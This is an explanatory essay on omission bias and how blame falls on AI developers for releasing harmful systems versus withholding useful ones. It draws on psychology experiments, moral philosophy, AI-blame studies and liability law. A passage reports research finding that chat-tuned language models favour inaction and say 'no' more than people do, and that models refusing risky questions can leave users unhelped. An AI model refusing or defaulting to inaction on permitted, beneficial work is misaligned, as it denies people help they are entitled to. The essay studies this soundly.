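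Yeung and colleagues found that omission bias was larger for judgements of morality and blame than for decisions. That fits a developer that has little omission bias of its own but expects other people to blame it more for releasing harmful AI than for holding back useful AI. There were some signs of publication bias, the tendency of journals to print striking results and leave out dull ones, but the effect remained after most of the corrections the researchers tried.

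In the original tennis experiment, every student saw all the endings side by side, which may have encouraged them to draw distinctions. Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020), in *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, repeated it with 313 Americans recruited online, each of whom saw only one ending of each story. They registered their plan before collecting any data, so they couldn't adjust the analysis to suit the results. People again rated the act as more immoral than the omission, by 0.45 standard deviations in the tennis story and 0.47 in the car-crash story. They also awarded the victim more compensation for the act, by 0.53 and 0.40 standard deviations respectively. This design is closer to how the public assigns blame, since people who read about a harmful release don't usually see the version of events in which the company held back.

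### Punishment with real money

Condemning a character in a story is free, but Handfield, Thrasher and colleagues (2021), in *Asymmetry and symmetry of acts and omissions in punishment*, made people pay to punish. In their main experiment, 210 people played a repeated game in groups of five. In one version, a player could press a red button to gain 40 units of money, which cost a victim 120. Two others could then press green buttons to restore the victim's loss, for a total of 40 units of their own money. If the red player took the money and neither green player repaired the loss, a bystander could propose fines for any of the three, and the victim could accept or reject the proposal. The bystander and the victim together paid one unit for every three units of fines.

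In a second version, the victim lost something only after two red presses and one failure to press green. Fining omissions was the cheaper way to protect the group in this version because it meant fining only one person.

People still preferred to fine those who acted. In the version with one act and two omissions, bystanders fined only the act in 15% of harmful rounds and only the omissions in 5%. They fined both in 35% and nobody in 45%. The figures were similar when omissions were cheaper to punish. In a follow-up with 138 people, where harm required two acts and two omissions, all 23 groups fined acts more heavily on average, with a mean fine of 4.17 for an act and 1.17 for an omission.

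Handfield and colleagues were struck by how often people punished omissions. Of the people in the main experiment who ever proposed a fine, 78% fined somebody at least once for failing to act. A company that holds back something useful therefore can't assume it will escape blame. However, the game made such blame unusually easy, because everyone could see who had refused to press the green button and exactly what the refusal had cost. Refusing also meant leaving another player's theft in place, which is different from withholding a new benefit.

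### Why people blame acts more

Many people think that an act causes harm and an omission only lets it happen. Of the 26 students who judged John's recommendation more harshly and gave clear answers about causation, 22 said that he played a greater part in causing the illness when he recommended the dressing. When someone fails to act, the harm usually has another obvious cause, such as the opponent's own choice of dressing. When a developer withholds a medical model, the obvious cause of a patient's death is the disease.

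Spranca and colleagues tested this more closely with pairs of cases that differed in one respect at a time. In one pair, a soldier who wants to avoid a dangerous mission makes sure a radio message doesn't get through. Of 27 students, 14 (52%) judged him less harshly if the message would have failed even if he hadn't been there. A developer that never releases a model can make the same excuse, that patients would be no better off if the company had never existed, but the company does exist and could have helped them.

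A second explanation is that acts look more intentional. In the replication, people thought John and the witness intended the harm more when they acted than when they didn't, by 0.28 and 0.58 standard deviations, although the stories described the same motives either way. The differences in perceived causation were smaller, at 0.27 and 0.21. But the researchers measured causation by asking whether John or the witness understood what their behaviour would do, which is closer to measuring knowledge.

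Social norms are a third possible explanation. Societies have many rules against doing particular things and fewer rules that require people to do something. In the button game, 51% of players thought it fairer to punish the harmful act, 30% thought it equally fair to punish either, and 19% thought it fairer to punish the omission. These views predicted how players punished. The researchers estimated that a player who most strongly favoured punishing the act would spend 2.6 units more on punishing an act than on punishing an omission, compared with 0.6 units more for a player who thought both equally fair. However, the players gave their views after the game, so some may have been justifying what they had already done.

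Such norms may exist partly because they are easy to enforce. Handfield and colleagues give the example of litter on a beach, which one person dropped but everybody nearby failed to pick up. Punishing the litterer takes far less effort than punishing everybody else. Similarly, it is easier to blame one company for releasing a harmful medical AI model than to decide which companies to blame when nobody releases a good one, since every company that could have built it failed to act.

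Regret is a weaker explanation for blame. People usually expect to feel worse about a loss that follows from something they did than about one that follows from inaction. When Baron and Ritov asked 62 students about two investors who had made the same disappointing profit, 42 thought the one who had kept his shares would feel better than the one who had switched. But in the replication of the tennis and car-crash stories, people thought the characters would regret their omissions slightly more than their acts. This may be because those characters were trying to cause harm and could have done more to cause it. Fear of regret might still make an honest manager reluctant to release a model, even if it can't explain why the public blames her.

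People may also choose harmful omissions because they know others will judge them less harshly. DeScioli, Christner and Kurzban (2011) argue in *The omission strategy* that choosing to do harm by omission is a separate habit from judging other people's omissions leniently, and that the lenient judgments can explain the choice. If so, a developer who thinks that releasing a harmful model and withholding a useful one are equally bad could still prefer to withhold, because it would expect less condemnation.

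### When the difference shrinks or reverses

The preference for omissions depends on what people expect somebody to do. If Bob promised to water a neighbour's plants and didn't, people are more likely to say that his failure killed them than that anyone else's did. Some of the students who judged the silent witness as harshly as the lying one said that she had a duty to tell the truth. Yeung and colleagues found some evidence that the responsibilities attached to a role affect the size of the omission bias, although they had too few studies to be sure.

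*Omission and commission in judgment and decision making* (Feldman, Kutscher and Yay, 2020) explains the difference in reactions to acts and omissions by what people consider normal. People react more strongly to an outcome when it follows from unusual behaviour, and in many experiments doing nothing is the usual course. The paper's main counterexample is a set of 2002 experiments by Marcel Zeelenberg and colleagues, in which the decision followed an earlier loss. People then expected the decision-maker to change something, and the usual pattern of more regret for acting than for doing nothing weakened and sometimes reversed.

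The effect of deciding on behalf of others is less clear. Scientific American's *Which Flu Risk Would You Take?* describes an online study in which 2,400 people imagined a flu with a 10% chance of being fatal and a vaccine with a 5% chance of being fatal. They answered as a patient, a parent, a physician or a medical director who sets guidelines. People were more likely to refuse the vaccine, the riskier choice, when deciding for themselves than for somebody else, so responsibility for others apparently made them more willing to act.

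The brain-damage experiment gave no sign that an official role reduces the bias. The average preference for inaction was 11 points for students playing a physician, 14 for those playing a patient and 23 for those playing a public health official, though these differences could easily be due to chance. The online study was far larger and its participants made a plain choice, so it probably deserves more weight.

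How much the public blames an AI developer for withholding a system depends largely on whether people think the developer has a duty to provide it. If a company has contracted to supply a hospital, or a government relies on its model to detect disease outbreaks, withholding the system breaks an expectation and may attract as much blame as a harmful release.

### From students to executives

Most participants in these experiments were students or online volunteers who read short stories about strangers. The retired judges in the tort study were an exception. Executives and officials have training, colleagues, legal advice and careers to protect. The stories give exact consequences, but executives and officials usually face uncertain ones. They may care less about the difference between acts and omissions, or may learn from experience which mistakes get people dismissed.

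*Do the Right Thing* reports an experiment in which accountability affected advertising agency staff considerably differently than it had affected participants in laboratory studies. In a simulated meeting about an advertisement, accountability didn't always lead staff to stress the most accurate information, and sometimes encouraged them to stress whatever was acceptable to the people they answered to. Reviewing the wider research in *Bridging Individual, Interpersonal, and Institutional Approaches to Judgment and Decision Making*, Lerner and Tetlock (2003) likewise concluded that accountability can reduce a bias, leave it unchanged or make it worse, depending on the conditions.

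The drug experiment therefore doesn't show that making AI executives more accountable will make them more cautious. An executive who answers to a safety committee may delay a release for fear of injuring someone, but one who answers to investors waiting for revenue may find the delay harder to defend.

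## Whether it is a mistake to blame acts more than omissions

Psychologists call the pattern in these experiments omission bias, which implies that it is a mistake. Many moral philosophers disagree, because they think doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it. If they are right, a company that releases a harmful AI system may deserve more blame than one that holds back a useful system.

Doing and allowing don't match acts and omissions perfectly. In *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, the philosopher Philippa Foot (1967) gave the example of an actor who spoils a play by failing to turn up. The actor spoils it by an omission, but doesn't merely allow something else to spoil it. Still, releasing a harmful system usually counts as doing harm, and withholding a useful one usually counts as allowing it.

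### The case that it is an error

In 1975 the philosopher James Rachels imagined two men who each want a young cousin dead. Smith drowns his cousin in the bath. Jones plans to do the same, but finds his cousin already unconscious under the water and lets him die. Rachels thought Jones behaved as badly as Smith, and concluded that killing is in itself no worse than letting someone die.

Shelly Kagan, also a critic of the distinction, found that this method is flawed because other pairs of cases give the opposite answer. Fiona Woollard describes one such pair in *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing II*. A mountain rescuer is driving two dying people to hospital. She may drive past a man in the path of a rolling boulder if stopping to save him would mean the other two die. But if the boulder is blocking the road, she may not push it onto him to get through. Kagan argues that a factor can matter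 in one situation and not in another, so a single pair of cases can't settle the question.

In *Nonconsequentialist decisions*, the psychologist Jonathan Baron (1994) defends consequentialism, the view that we should choose whatever we expect to have the best consequences. His argument doesn't rely on reactions to stories. He asks which rule we would want other people to follow if we set aside our existing moral opinions. One rule forbids only harmful acts. The other also forbids harmful omissions, so people must help whenever not helping would do more harm than helping, counting the helper's own effort and regret. Baron argues that we would get more of what we want if others followed the second rule, so we have reason to support it.

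Baron applies this to a choice like the one in the flu-vaccine experiment. A girl's chance of dying is 10 in 10,000 without a vaccine and 5 in 10,000 with it. She should want a doctor who will give it to her. If the doctor refuses because he doesn't want to cause a death, he doubles her risk. Similarly, if the medical model works as hoped, each of its million users has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting treatment in time because of it and a 1 in 20,000 chance of being injured by it. Before they know how it will affect them, they have good reason to want it released.

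Baron thinks people learn the rule against harmful acts from ordinary cases, where harmful acts are usually more intentional than harmful omissions, and keep applying it even when the act and the omission are equally intentional. He accepts that simple rules may be good enough for everyday life, but some decisions are important enough to justify the effort of working out the consequences. A company with months to decide about a release can surely make that effort.

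Other critics think the distinction depends on wording. In an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, 72% of people preferred a plan that would certainly save 200 of 600 people to a gamble with the same average result. When the researchers described the same plan as one in which 400 people would die, only 22% chose it. An injury from a medical model sounds like a loss, while a missed diagnosis sounds like the absence of a gain. Frances Kamm, who defends the distinction, replies that this can't be the whole explanation. In her example, it is wrong for a driver taking five people to get a life-saving antidote to run over a man who is blocking the road, even though the five also stand to lose their lives.

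Baron's example is persuasive partly because the same girl bears the risk and gets the protection. He leaves aside how to add up harms to different people, and many release decisions depend on that.

### Applying the reversal test to a delay

In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) proposed a way to detect an irrational preference for leaving things as they are. They applied it to proposals to raise human intelligence, but it works for anything that can go up or down, including the length of a delay, such as a company's plan to hold back its medical model for six months.

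1. Somebody proposes a three-month delay instead, and the managers say that this would do more harm than good.
2. Ask them about a nine-month delay. If they think this would also be worse, they are claiming that six months is better than anything on either side of it.
3. Very few of the possible lengths can be the best one, so the managers should be able to explain why theirs is.
4. If they can't, they may simply be attached to the existing plan.

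They may have a good explanation. A trial might report its results in the sixth month, or the cost of changing the date might outweigh the gain. They could also argue that releasing earlier risks a lot for little benefit. Uncertainty alone isn't enough, because the results could be better than expected as well as worse. But a company that would welcome any further delay passes the test easily, no matter how many patients it fails to help.

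Bostrom and Ord's second version, the double reversal test, is harder to answer. Suppose many doctors retire and missed diagnoses rise. Releasing the medical model would bring them back down to the old level, and most people would want the company to do it. Some years later, new doctors arrive, and missed diagnoses will fall below the old level if the company leaves the model running. If it seems absurd to switch the model off to prevent that, there is a strong case that releasing it would have been good even without the shortage. The two situations aren't quite the same, though, because by then the company would have years of evidence about the model's faults.

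Both versions compare only consequences. Bostrom and Ord leave open whether the difference between acting and allowing matters in other ways. A manager can therefore agree that releasing the AI would help more people than it would injure, and still object that the company has no right to injure anyone.

### A stronger claim not to be harmed

Foot thought that there was something wrong with us for letting people starve in distant countries, but that sending them poisoned food would be morally different. She explained this by distinguishing negative duties, such as the duty not to injure people, from positive duties to help them, which are generally less strict.

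One of Foot's examples is close to a release decision. A hospital could save five patients by making a certain gas, but making it would send lethal fumes into the room of a sixth patient who can't be moved. Foot found this much harder to justify than giving a scarce drug to five patients instead of to one who needs the whole supply, although one person dies and five live in both cases. She didn't claim that injuring one person is wrong no matter how many others it would help.

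Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, appealed to people's authority over their own bodies to defend the view that their claim not to be harmed is stronger than their claim to be helped. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, he argued that if others could rightly injure a man whenever they stood to gain more than he stood to lose, he would have no real say over his body, and it would belong to the community. Frances Howard-Snyder objected that this doesn't explain why he needs protection from harm in particular, since we could just as well give priority to rights over the upper half of the body.

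Woollard tries to justify treating doing harm as worse than failing to prevent it. On her account, doing harm intrudes on what belongs to the victim, while a duty to prevent harm makes the helper use her own body or belongings for someone else. She argues that nothing really belongs to us unless we have some protection against both. This seems to support protecting patients from injury more strongly than it supports letting companies withhold useful systems. A company has no body to protect, and having to sell access to a finished model is a much smaller intrusion than having to give up a kidney.

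Even if people have a stronger claim not to be harmed than to be helped, violating that claim doesn't necessarily deserve more blame. Quinn pointed out that the police can justify entering a house without permission more easily than an ordinary citizen can, yet an unjustified police break-in is at least as bad as a citizen's. He thought that blame depends much more on motive and expected harm than on how easily a right can be overridden.

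In the earlier example of the release rule, with a benefit of 100 and a harm of 400, counting harm twice as heavily as benefit lowered the highest acceptable risk to about 11%. If one company releases a system with a 15% risk and another holds back a system with a 5% risk, both decisions are wrong by this standard. But the release loses an average of 35 units (85 − 120), while holding back gives up an average of 55 (95 − 40). If the motives are similar, and the second company had a duty to offer its system at all, that company deserves more blame, even though harm already counts double.

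### Intentions, causes and limits

There are also practical reasons to blame acts more, since it is usually easier to prove causation and intent for acts than for omissions. These reasons are weak in release decisions, because companies normally withhold finished models on purpose. Managers who approve a delay despite an internal forecast that it will deny 1,000 people timely treatment understand the harm as well as managers who release a model despite a forecast of 1,000 injuries.

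Causes aren't always clear after a release either. When a patient follows a model's bad advice, the company, the model and the patient have all contributed to the result. Woollard argues that applying the distinction to people who design and use machines depends partly on norms that society hasn't yet settled. Outsiders may reasonably hesitate to blame a company for withholding a model that might not have worked, but they have less reason to once a good trial has shown that it works.

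A duty to provide benefits could also be endless. Woollard warns that without the distinction, morality would either demand far greater sacrifices for strangers or allow people to kill to protect their own projects. Nobody could sensibly blame a company for every useful thing it fails to build. But a duty to offer an existing model at a price that covers its costs is much more limited.

### When one company alone has the system

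That duty is strongest when patients can't get the same help elsewhere. In a reply printed with Foot's essay, Elizabeth Anscombe considered a doctor who can use a scarce drug to save either one patient or five. She thought that if he saves the one, he wrongs none of the others, because he didn't owe the drug to any of them in particular. But she thought he would wrong everyone who needed the drug if he let it go to waste.

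A useful model that nobody may use resembles the wasted drug in Anscombe's example. Releasing it to ten hospitals would still leave an eleventh with a complaint, because a company with spare computing capacity could serve that hospital too without taking anything from the other ten. But Anscombe's doctor knew that the drug worked. A company that expects its model to injure people has a reason to hold it back that he didn't have.

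When several companies could release the same harmful system, each can say that another would have released it anyway. Howard-Snyder gives the example of a Gestapo officer who tortures a prisoner to death. If he had stayed home sick, a colleague would have done the same at the same time. He still killed the prisoner, and his colleague's readiness doesn't excuse him. The release rule doesn't count harm that would have happened anyway, but we can't use it to decide who is responsible for that harm.

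In one of Jeff McMahan's examples of withdrawing help, a firefighter puts a net under a man falling from a burning building, and the man's enemy pulls it away. The enemy does harm rather than merely allowing it. For McMahan, withdrawing help counts as allowing harm only if the people who withdraw it also provided it, and it either needs more from them or hasn't yet taken effect. By this standard, a company that shuts down a chatbot on its own servers allows harm, even though the shutdown is an act. A government that forces the shutdown looks more like the man's enemy. It may be justified in protecting people from injury, but the help wasn't its own to withhold.

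### Consent and imposed risk

Quinn's argument rests on a person's right to decide what happens to her own body, so it has little force when she has agreed to the risk. If she knows how often the medical model makes mistakes and decides to use it, the company hasn't overridden her wishes. Her consent doesn't cover a fault that the company found in testing and hid. She also can't consent for other people. If she follows the model's advice to ignore an infection, she may pass it on to a neighbour who never used the model. The neighbour bears a risk without getting any of the benefit, like the sixth patient in Foot's hospital.

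However, a strict rule against doing harm would forbid too much. Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill argue that almost anything we do may cause unforeseeable harm in the distant future. If doing harm is always harder to justify than allowing it, we should do as little as possible, and no company should release anything. The possibility that releases also have unforeseen benefits doesn't solve this problem. Woollard, Howard-Snyder and Unruh (2025) explain in *Notes to Doing vs. Allowing Harm* that Mogensen and MacAskill think doing good has no special moral importance to match that of doing harm.

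Charlotte Unruh's answer depends on whether an action, judged in advance, raises anyone's risk of harm. A medical model that works as hoped lowers the risk for most users but may raise it for some, such as people who write in a language the model handles poorly. The company would need to warn those people or exclude them from the release.

Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and rejects a comparison with Russian roulette. But surgeons normally ask the patient first, and a company can't ask everyone on Earth. Häggström, who is 58, complains that the head of Anthropic has more influence than almost anyone else on whether Häggström will live to 65. People who would die while waiting for better medicine haven't agreed to wait either. Someone who accepts Quinn's view, though, would say that we need people's permission to put them in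 danger but not to leave them alone.

### Delay for profit and permanent harm

Suppose a company holds back its medical model for a year because the model would take customers from an older product. The managers accept that some patients will miss treatment, but their plan doesn't depend on it. In Foot's terms, they have failed to help, and how badly they have behaved depends on how strict their duty to help was.

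Now suppose the company also sells drugs for advanced cancer, and delays the model because earlier diagnosis would reduce sales. This plan works only if patients are diagnosed late. Foot discusses people who let a beggar starve to get his body for medical research, and suggests that we would see this as a breach of the duty not to injure him. By the same reasoning, the company's delay is about as bad as releasing a harmful model for money. Its managers are in much the same position as Jones, who stood to inherit a fortune if his cousin died.

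Permanent harm doesn't by itself justify extra blame for releases, since a death caused by delay is permanent too. But a company can't reverse a release once people have downloaded the model, as it could a decision to wait. The company should include this difference when it estimates the harm of release, and critics who accept that estimate shouldn't then add more blame for the same reason.

### Whether to call it a bias

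The disagreement between Baron and Quinn shows why Tetlock and Boettger hesitated to call the choices in their drug experiment irrational. By Baron's standard, somebody who rejects a drug that would save more people than it kills is making a mistake, but by Quinn's, they may be respecting people's right not to be killed for the benefit of others. Neither view excuses the people in the experiment who passed the decision to somebody else.

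Baron himself warned against using psychology to beat political opponents. He advised researchers to apply the word "bias" to particular arguments, never to whole positions or people. On its own, "somebody might be injured" is a poor argument against a release that would prevent many more injuries, but the company may have better reasons to wait.

Blaming a company more for releasing a harmful system than for holding back a useful one reflects a real moral difference when the release endangers people who never agreed to the risk and gain nothing from it. The extra blame is much harder to defend when informed users chose the system, no other company could have supplied it, and managers would have known the likely harm from either decision. In those cases, the main remaining difference may be that the victims of a release can be identified.

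A thought experiment can separate the two. Suppose a company's own trial shows that its medical model works, but the company shelves it to protect an older product. Five years later, a hospital runs the model on old records and publishes the names of patients it would have helped. If people are then much angrier than when they had only the trial results, they are reacting to the names, because the company's decision and what it knew at the time haven't changed.

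## Experiments and surveys on blame when AI is involved

When an AI system hurts somebody, people can blame the system itself, the company that built it or the organisation that used it. A developer deciding whether to release a system cares mainly about its own share of the blame. Many experiments instead measure how much people blame the machine, so they are a poor guide to how much blame a developer should expect.

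### Managers who fear lawsuits

Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and Matz (2020), in *The Managerial Effects of Algorithmic Fairness Activism*, tested how arguments about biased AI affect business decisions. They recruited about 1,000 American adults with management experience for two studies. Everyone read two cases in which a company had built its own software and had to decide whether to use it. One company's software scored job applications, and about 71% of the people it recommended for technical jobs were men. The other, a bank, had software that charged Black and Latino borrowers about 0.03 percentage points more interest than white borrowers. In both cases the existing methods produced more unequal results than the software. A third of the managers saw figures that showed this, a third could click to see them, and a third were not told.

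Seeing the figures raised managers' recommendations of the software by 0.65 standard deviations in one study and 0.55 in the other. Managers who saw the figures also thought lawsuits and bad publicity were less likely.

One of the studies also tested how opinion articles affected managers. Some managers read an article arguing that companies should avoid AI because nobody can fully remove its bias. Compared with reading no article, this lowered their recommendations by 0.28 standard deviations, but it had no clear effect on their yes-or-no answers. Others read that biased software can still be fairer than biased people, which raised recommendations by 0.19 standard deviations. Managers who read the first article rated lawsuits as clearly more likely than did those who read the second. Neither article contained any facts about the two companies, so the managers' fear of blame depended partly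 on which argument they had just read.

The managers then rated the software again, this time supposing that engineers had spent six months trying to make it fairer, which is much like asking about a short delay. The extra work raised recommendations by 0.45 standard deviations among managers who had heard nothing about the existing methods, but by only about 0.19 among those who had seen the figures. People who know what is wrong with the existing methods may see less point in waiting for a better replacement, although some of these managers had probably already rated the software too highly to raise their ratings much.

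Cowgill and colleagues point out that human decisions are harder to audit than software. A company that goes back to human reviewers may therefore reduce its risk of a lawsuit without reducing discrimination. In the release model, this lowers the share of the harm that the company pays for, but not the harm itself.

The survey included a question about how likely lawsuits were if the company adopted the software, but none about how likely they were if it kept its old methods. We therefore can't tell whether the managers expected less blame for discrimination by their own staff or just hadn't thought about it.

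### Blame for the developer

Most of the human experiments were about individuals, whereas an AI developer is usually a company. This difference may not matter much. *Guilty Artificial Minds* (2021) compared a person, a company and a robot in the same situation, varying what each knew and whether harm resulted. People blamed the company about as much as the person, and the robot somewhat less.

*Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) asked separately about an AI system, its developer and its user, in three studies with 1,153 people. In one story, a woman goes to an emergency room with signs of a heart attack. The hospital's AI system classifies her as non-critical, and she waits eight hours. In some versions she sees a doctor and gets medication, and in others she dies. The system's output includes either no reason for the classification, the reason that she has no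 pre-existing conditions, or the reason that she is a woman.

People blamed both the developer and the hospital more if Taylor died, and more if the system discriminated against her. Discrimination had a larger effect than her death on blame for the developer (0.06 against 0.02 on a standard measure of effect size), while her death had the larger effect on blame for the hospital (0.07 against 0.02). Lima and colleagues suggest that people blame each party for what it controls. The developer determines how the system explains its decisions, and the hospital decides whether to use it on patients. If so, a company that releases a faulty medical model may be blamed more when the fault looks like prejudice than when an equally deadly fault looks like bad luck.

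Lima and colleagues also used a story about a rejected job application, which people rated as only moderately harmful, at 3.9 on a scale from 0 to 6. They thought people might have seen the rejection as a lost opportunity rather than a clear harm. People might see a delayed AI system the same way.

Studies of car crashes disagree about whether automation increases blame. According to *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming*, people in one study held a self-driving car less responsible than a human driver for an equally serious accident. In another, people judged the automated crash more harshly, put more blame on the automation and its designers, and thought the victims deserved more compensation. Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Road Rage Against the Machine*, also found extra blame for driverless cars from people and from AI language models.

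Even a small amount of extra blame could cancel out the advantage of a safer product. Suppose automated cars that are 10% safer replaced human drivers, as in the earlier example. If people assigned 12% more blame for each death caused by an automated car than for one caused by a human driver, total blame would rise slightly even though fewer people died.

### Hiding behind the machine

People inside a company might hope that some of the blame will fall on an AI system instead of them. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2021), decision-makers could rid themselves of guilt more easily by delegating to a machine than to another person.

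Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, found that participants held an employee more responsible for a team's mistake when the other team member was an AI rather than a person. Participants in four studies considered a bank employee who processed loans with either an AI system or a colleague. An audit found that the team had made a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants, but nobody knew which member had caused it. Participants divided the responsibility on a scale from 0 to 100. They gave the employee 7 to 14 points more when the other member was an AI, even when they imagined themselves as the employee. One of the studies linked this to a belief that the AI had less freedom to choose what it did.

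The two results may be compatible, because someone who hands a task to a machine has distanced herself from the outcome, while someone who works alongside it could have stepped in. A manager who approves a release after an AI system has checked its safety may be more like the bank employee, and so may get more of the blame than she would if a colleague had checked it.

We can't learn much from either result about blame for the developer. The scale that Nyilasy and colleagues used did not include the bank or the company that built the AI, so participants could not record that they held either responsible. Blame for the machine could still matter to its maker if it replaces blame for people. In one of the experiments in *Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025), more blame for one party went with less for the other, whether that party was a human or a machine.

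### Machines that fail to act

The best-known experiments on machines and omissions use a runaway train. A repairman or a repair robot can save four miners by switching the train to a side track, where it will kill one. Malle, Scheutz and colleagues ran two online experiments with 316 people in total for *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?* (2015). People more strongly expected the robot than the human to sacrifice the one miner, and they blamed the robot more than the human for not switching the train.

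Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz (2021), in *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, tried a more gruesome version in Japan and the United States, in which stopping the train means opening a chute that drops one miner to his death. Participants gave their answers on a slider from no blame at all to the most blame possible. The averages for both countries together were:

| | Blame for opening the chute | Blame for doing nothing | Extra blame for acting |
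|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 41.2 | 14.3 | 26.9 |
| Robot | 42.4 | 23.7 | 18.7 |

People blamed the robot more than the human for doing nothing, but they blamed both more for acting than for doing nothing. This gap, known as omission bias, was about 30% smaller for the robot. In *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, Malle and Scheutz report that people blamed a robot more for inaction than for action, but the 2021 figures don't show this reversal.

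The difference between robots and humans is also uncertain. In the American half of the chute experiment, it could have been due to chance, although Komatsu and colleagues cite pooled results from more than 3,000 Americans that support it. By contrast, in an experiment described in PsyPost's *New scientific findings highlight the complexity of moral judgments of AI agents*, people blamed an AI more than a human for acting in the ordinary trolley problem, and blamed the two equally in a version involving a footbridge.

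These experiments measure blame placed on the machine. In the chute experiment, about 25% of American and 19% of Japanese participants who read about the robot rejected it as a target of moral judgement, some because they blamed its designers instead. The researchers excluded these participants before comparing the scores, so the analysis leaves out the people who would tell us most about blame for developers.

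One explanation for the extra blame is that people expect machines to care only about results. *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022) describes more than 80 experiments, from which the researchers concluded that people judge machines by outcomes and humans more by intentions. But people also care about whom a robot saves. In *Innocence over utilitarianism*, participants thought better of a robot that rescued one innocent accident victim than of one that rescued the two people who had caused the accident. A web survey of about 19,000 people found the same pattern.

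People's distrust of machines also varies by role. According to *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited*, people accept a human nurse's decision to medicate a patient by force, but not a machine's. They accept either nurse disobeying an order that might violate the patient's autonomy. Here people object to the machine acting but not to it refusing, which is the opposite of what the train experiments would lead us to expect. The patient's consent may explain the difference.

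These findings are more relevant to a release with limits than to a decision not to release. If the medical model refuses to discuss drug doses and a patient takes too much, people may see a machine that could have helped and didn't. Similarly, *I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors* (2021) found that people blamed a robot adviser more than a human one for recommending inaction (average blame was 5.3 for the robot and 3.4 for the human). The difference for recommending action was smaller and inconclusive. A company that makes its model refuse risky questions may therefore attract some blame for the refusals, if people who blame the machine also blame its maker.

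### Advice from AI models

A company could also ask an AI model whether to release a product, and the model may itself have an omission bias. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (2025), Cheung, Maier and Lieder gave 13 moral dilemmas to 285 Americans and four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. The models preferred inaction more strongly than the people did. In another experiment, most of the models also leaned towards answering "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice.

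*New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes how the researchers looked for the cause by comparing versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 model. They found strong biases in the version trained to be a chatbot, but not in the one that had only learned to predict text. Maier told Dolan that the biases came from training the model towards what the company and its users considered good behaviour. Perhaps the people who rated its answers punished harmful advice more than excessive caution, and so passed on their own omission bias, but comparing the finished models can't establish that.

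In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) criticised the earlier study for using only 13 dilemmas and few model families, and for concentrating on conflicts between good consequences and moral rules. They built a test with 218 scenarios, each in two versions. In one scenario, a driver has hit a deer. In the first version, a friend will put it out of its misery only if the driver asks. In the second, the friend will do it unless the driver objects. Answering "no" both times is inconsistent, because it leaves the deer suffering in the first version and lets it die in the second. Lee and colleagues count this as omission bias.

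The same method would work for a release. Somebody could ask a model, "Should we launch the medical model?" and, once the launch was scheduled, "Should we cancel it?" If the model answered "no" both times, the company's plan would depend on what it had already scheduled and very little on the effect on patients.

Eight models showed omission bias in 6% to 55% of the scenarios. Larger models had lower rates than smaller ones from the same family, with the rate falling from 49% to 11% in the Llama family. The model with the lowest rate, Gemini 2.0 Flash, made the opposite mistake unusually often, answering "yes" to both versions 23% of the time. Asking models to state a general moral principle before answering reduced omission bias on average, while asking them to argue against their first answer increased it.

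These rates probably exaggerate the problem. Lee and colleagues selected scenarios on which simulated philosophers disagreed. The average rate was about 30% for those scenarios but 17% for a random sample of all the valid ones. Inaction also always means answering "no" in their test, so a model that tends to answer "no" regardless of the question gets the same score as one that is biased toward inaction. Cheung and colleagues had already found that many models have this tendency to answer "no". The eight models are also well behind those that companies were using by late 2026.

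In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" could change models' moral answers. A company that wants a model's advice on a release should therefore at least ask the question several ways.

### Comparing a release with a delay

None of these experiments compares blame for a company that released a harmful AI system with blame for one that held back a useful system. The story about Taylor could be adapted to make this comparison. Half the participants would read that a newly released AI system misjudged her condition and she died. The others would read that a nurse made the same mistake while a developer was holding back a system that had passed its trials and would have caught it. Both groups would rate how much the developer was to blame. Further versions could replace Taylor with an estimated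 number of deaths, to separate omission bias from the effect of naming the victim.

A poll on whether companies should release AI more slowly wouldn't show how people assign blame, because people can favour caution without blaming a company that is less cautious or excusing one that waits too long. The answers would also depend on the wording. Managers became much keener on imperfect software once they knew how unequal the existing methods were, so a poll that mentions only the dangers of AI will probably find more support for delay than one that also mentions what people lose by waiting.

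## What happens to developers when a released AI system does harm

People injured by a released AI system can usually sue its developer under rules that courts worked out for cars, drugs and machinery. Dozens of families have done so over chatbots. Their cases are the best evidence of how a harmful release affects a developer, although most of the families' allegations about the companies are still unproven.

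### What an injured person has to prove

American law varies by state, but lawsuits over AI products usually combine claims of negligence, defective design and failure to warn.

Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care. The injured person must prove that the developer owed her a duty of care, that it was careless, that its carelessness caused her injury, and that she suffered a loss. In 1947 the judge Learned Hand described carelessness as skipping a precaution that costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent. If a $1 million safeguard would remove a one-in-ten chance of $50 million in injuries, the expected harm is $5 million, and a developer that leaves the safeguard out is negligent by this test.

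A claim of defective design doesn't require proof of carelessness. Courts in many states ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have made the product safer. The imaginary medical model gets 1,000 people treated in time and injures 50. Suppose a check on drug doses would have cut the injuries to 20 but made 10 people miss timely treatment. The check would have done more good than harm, so the design may be defective even though the model helped far more people than it hurt. If the check had made 100 people miss timely treatment, the company would have the better argument. Courts therefore give some weight to people who would lose from extra caution, at least when comparing two versions of the same product.

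Some states, including California, also let a plaintiff argue that a product was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), the parents suing in Raine v. OpenAI make this argument about ChatGPT.

A well-designed product can still need a warning. The plaintiff then has to show that a warning would have made a difference. In Florida, for example, she loses if she already knew about the risk or ignored the warnings the company gave.

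### Whether a chatbot's words are a product

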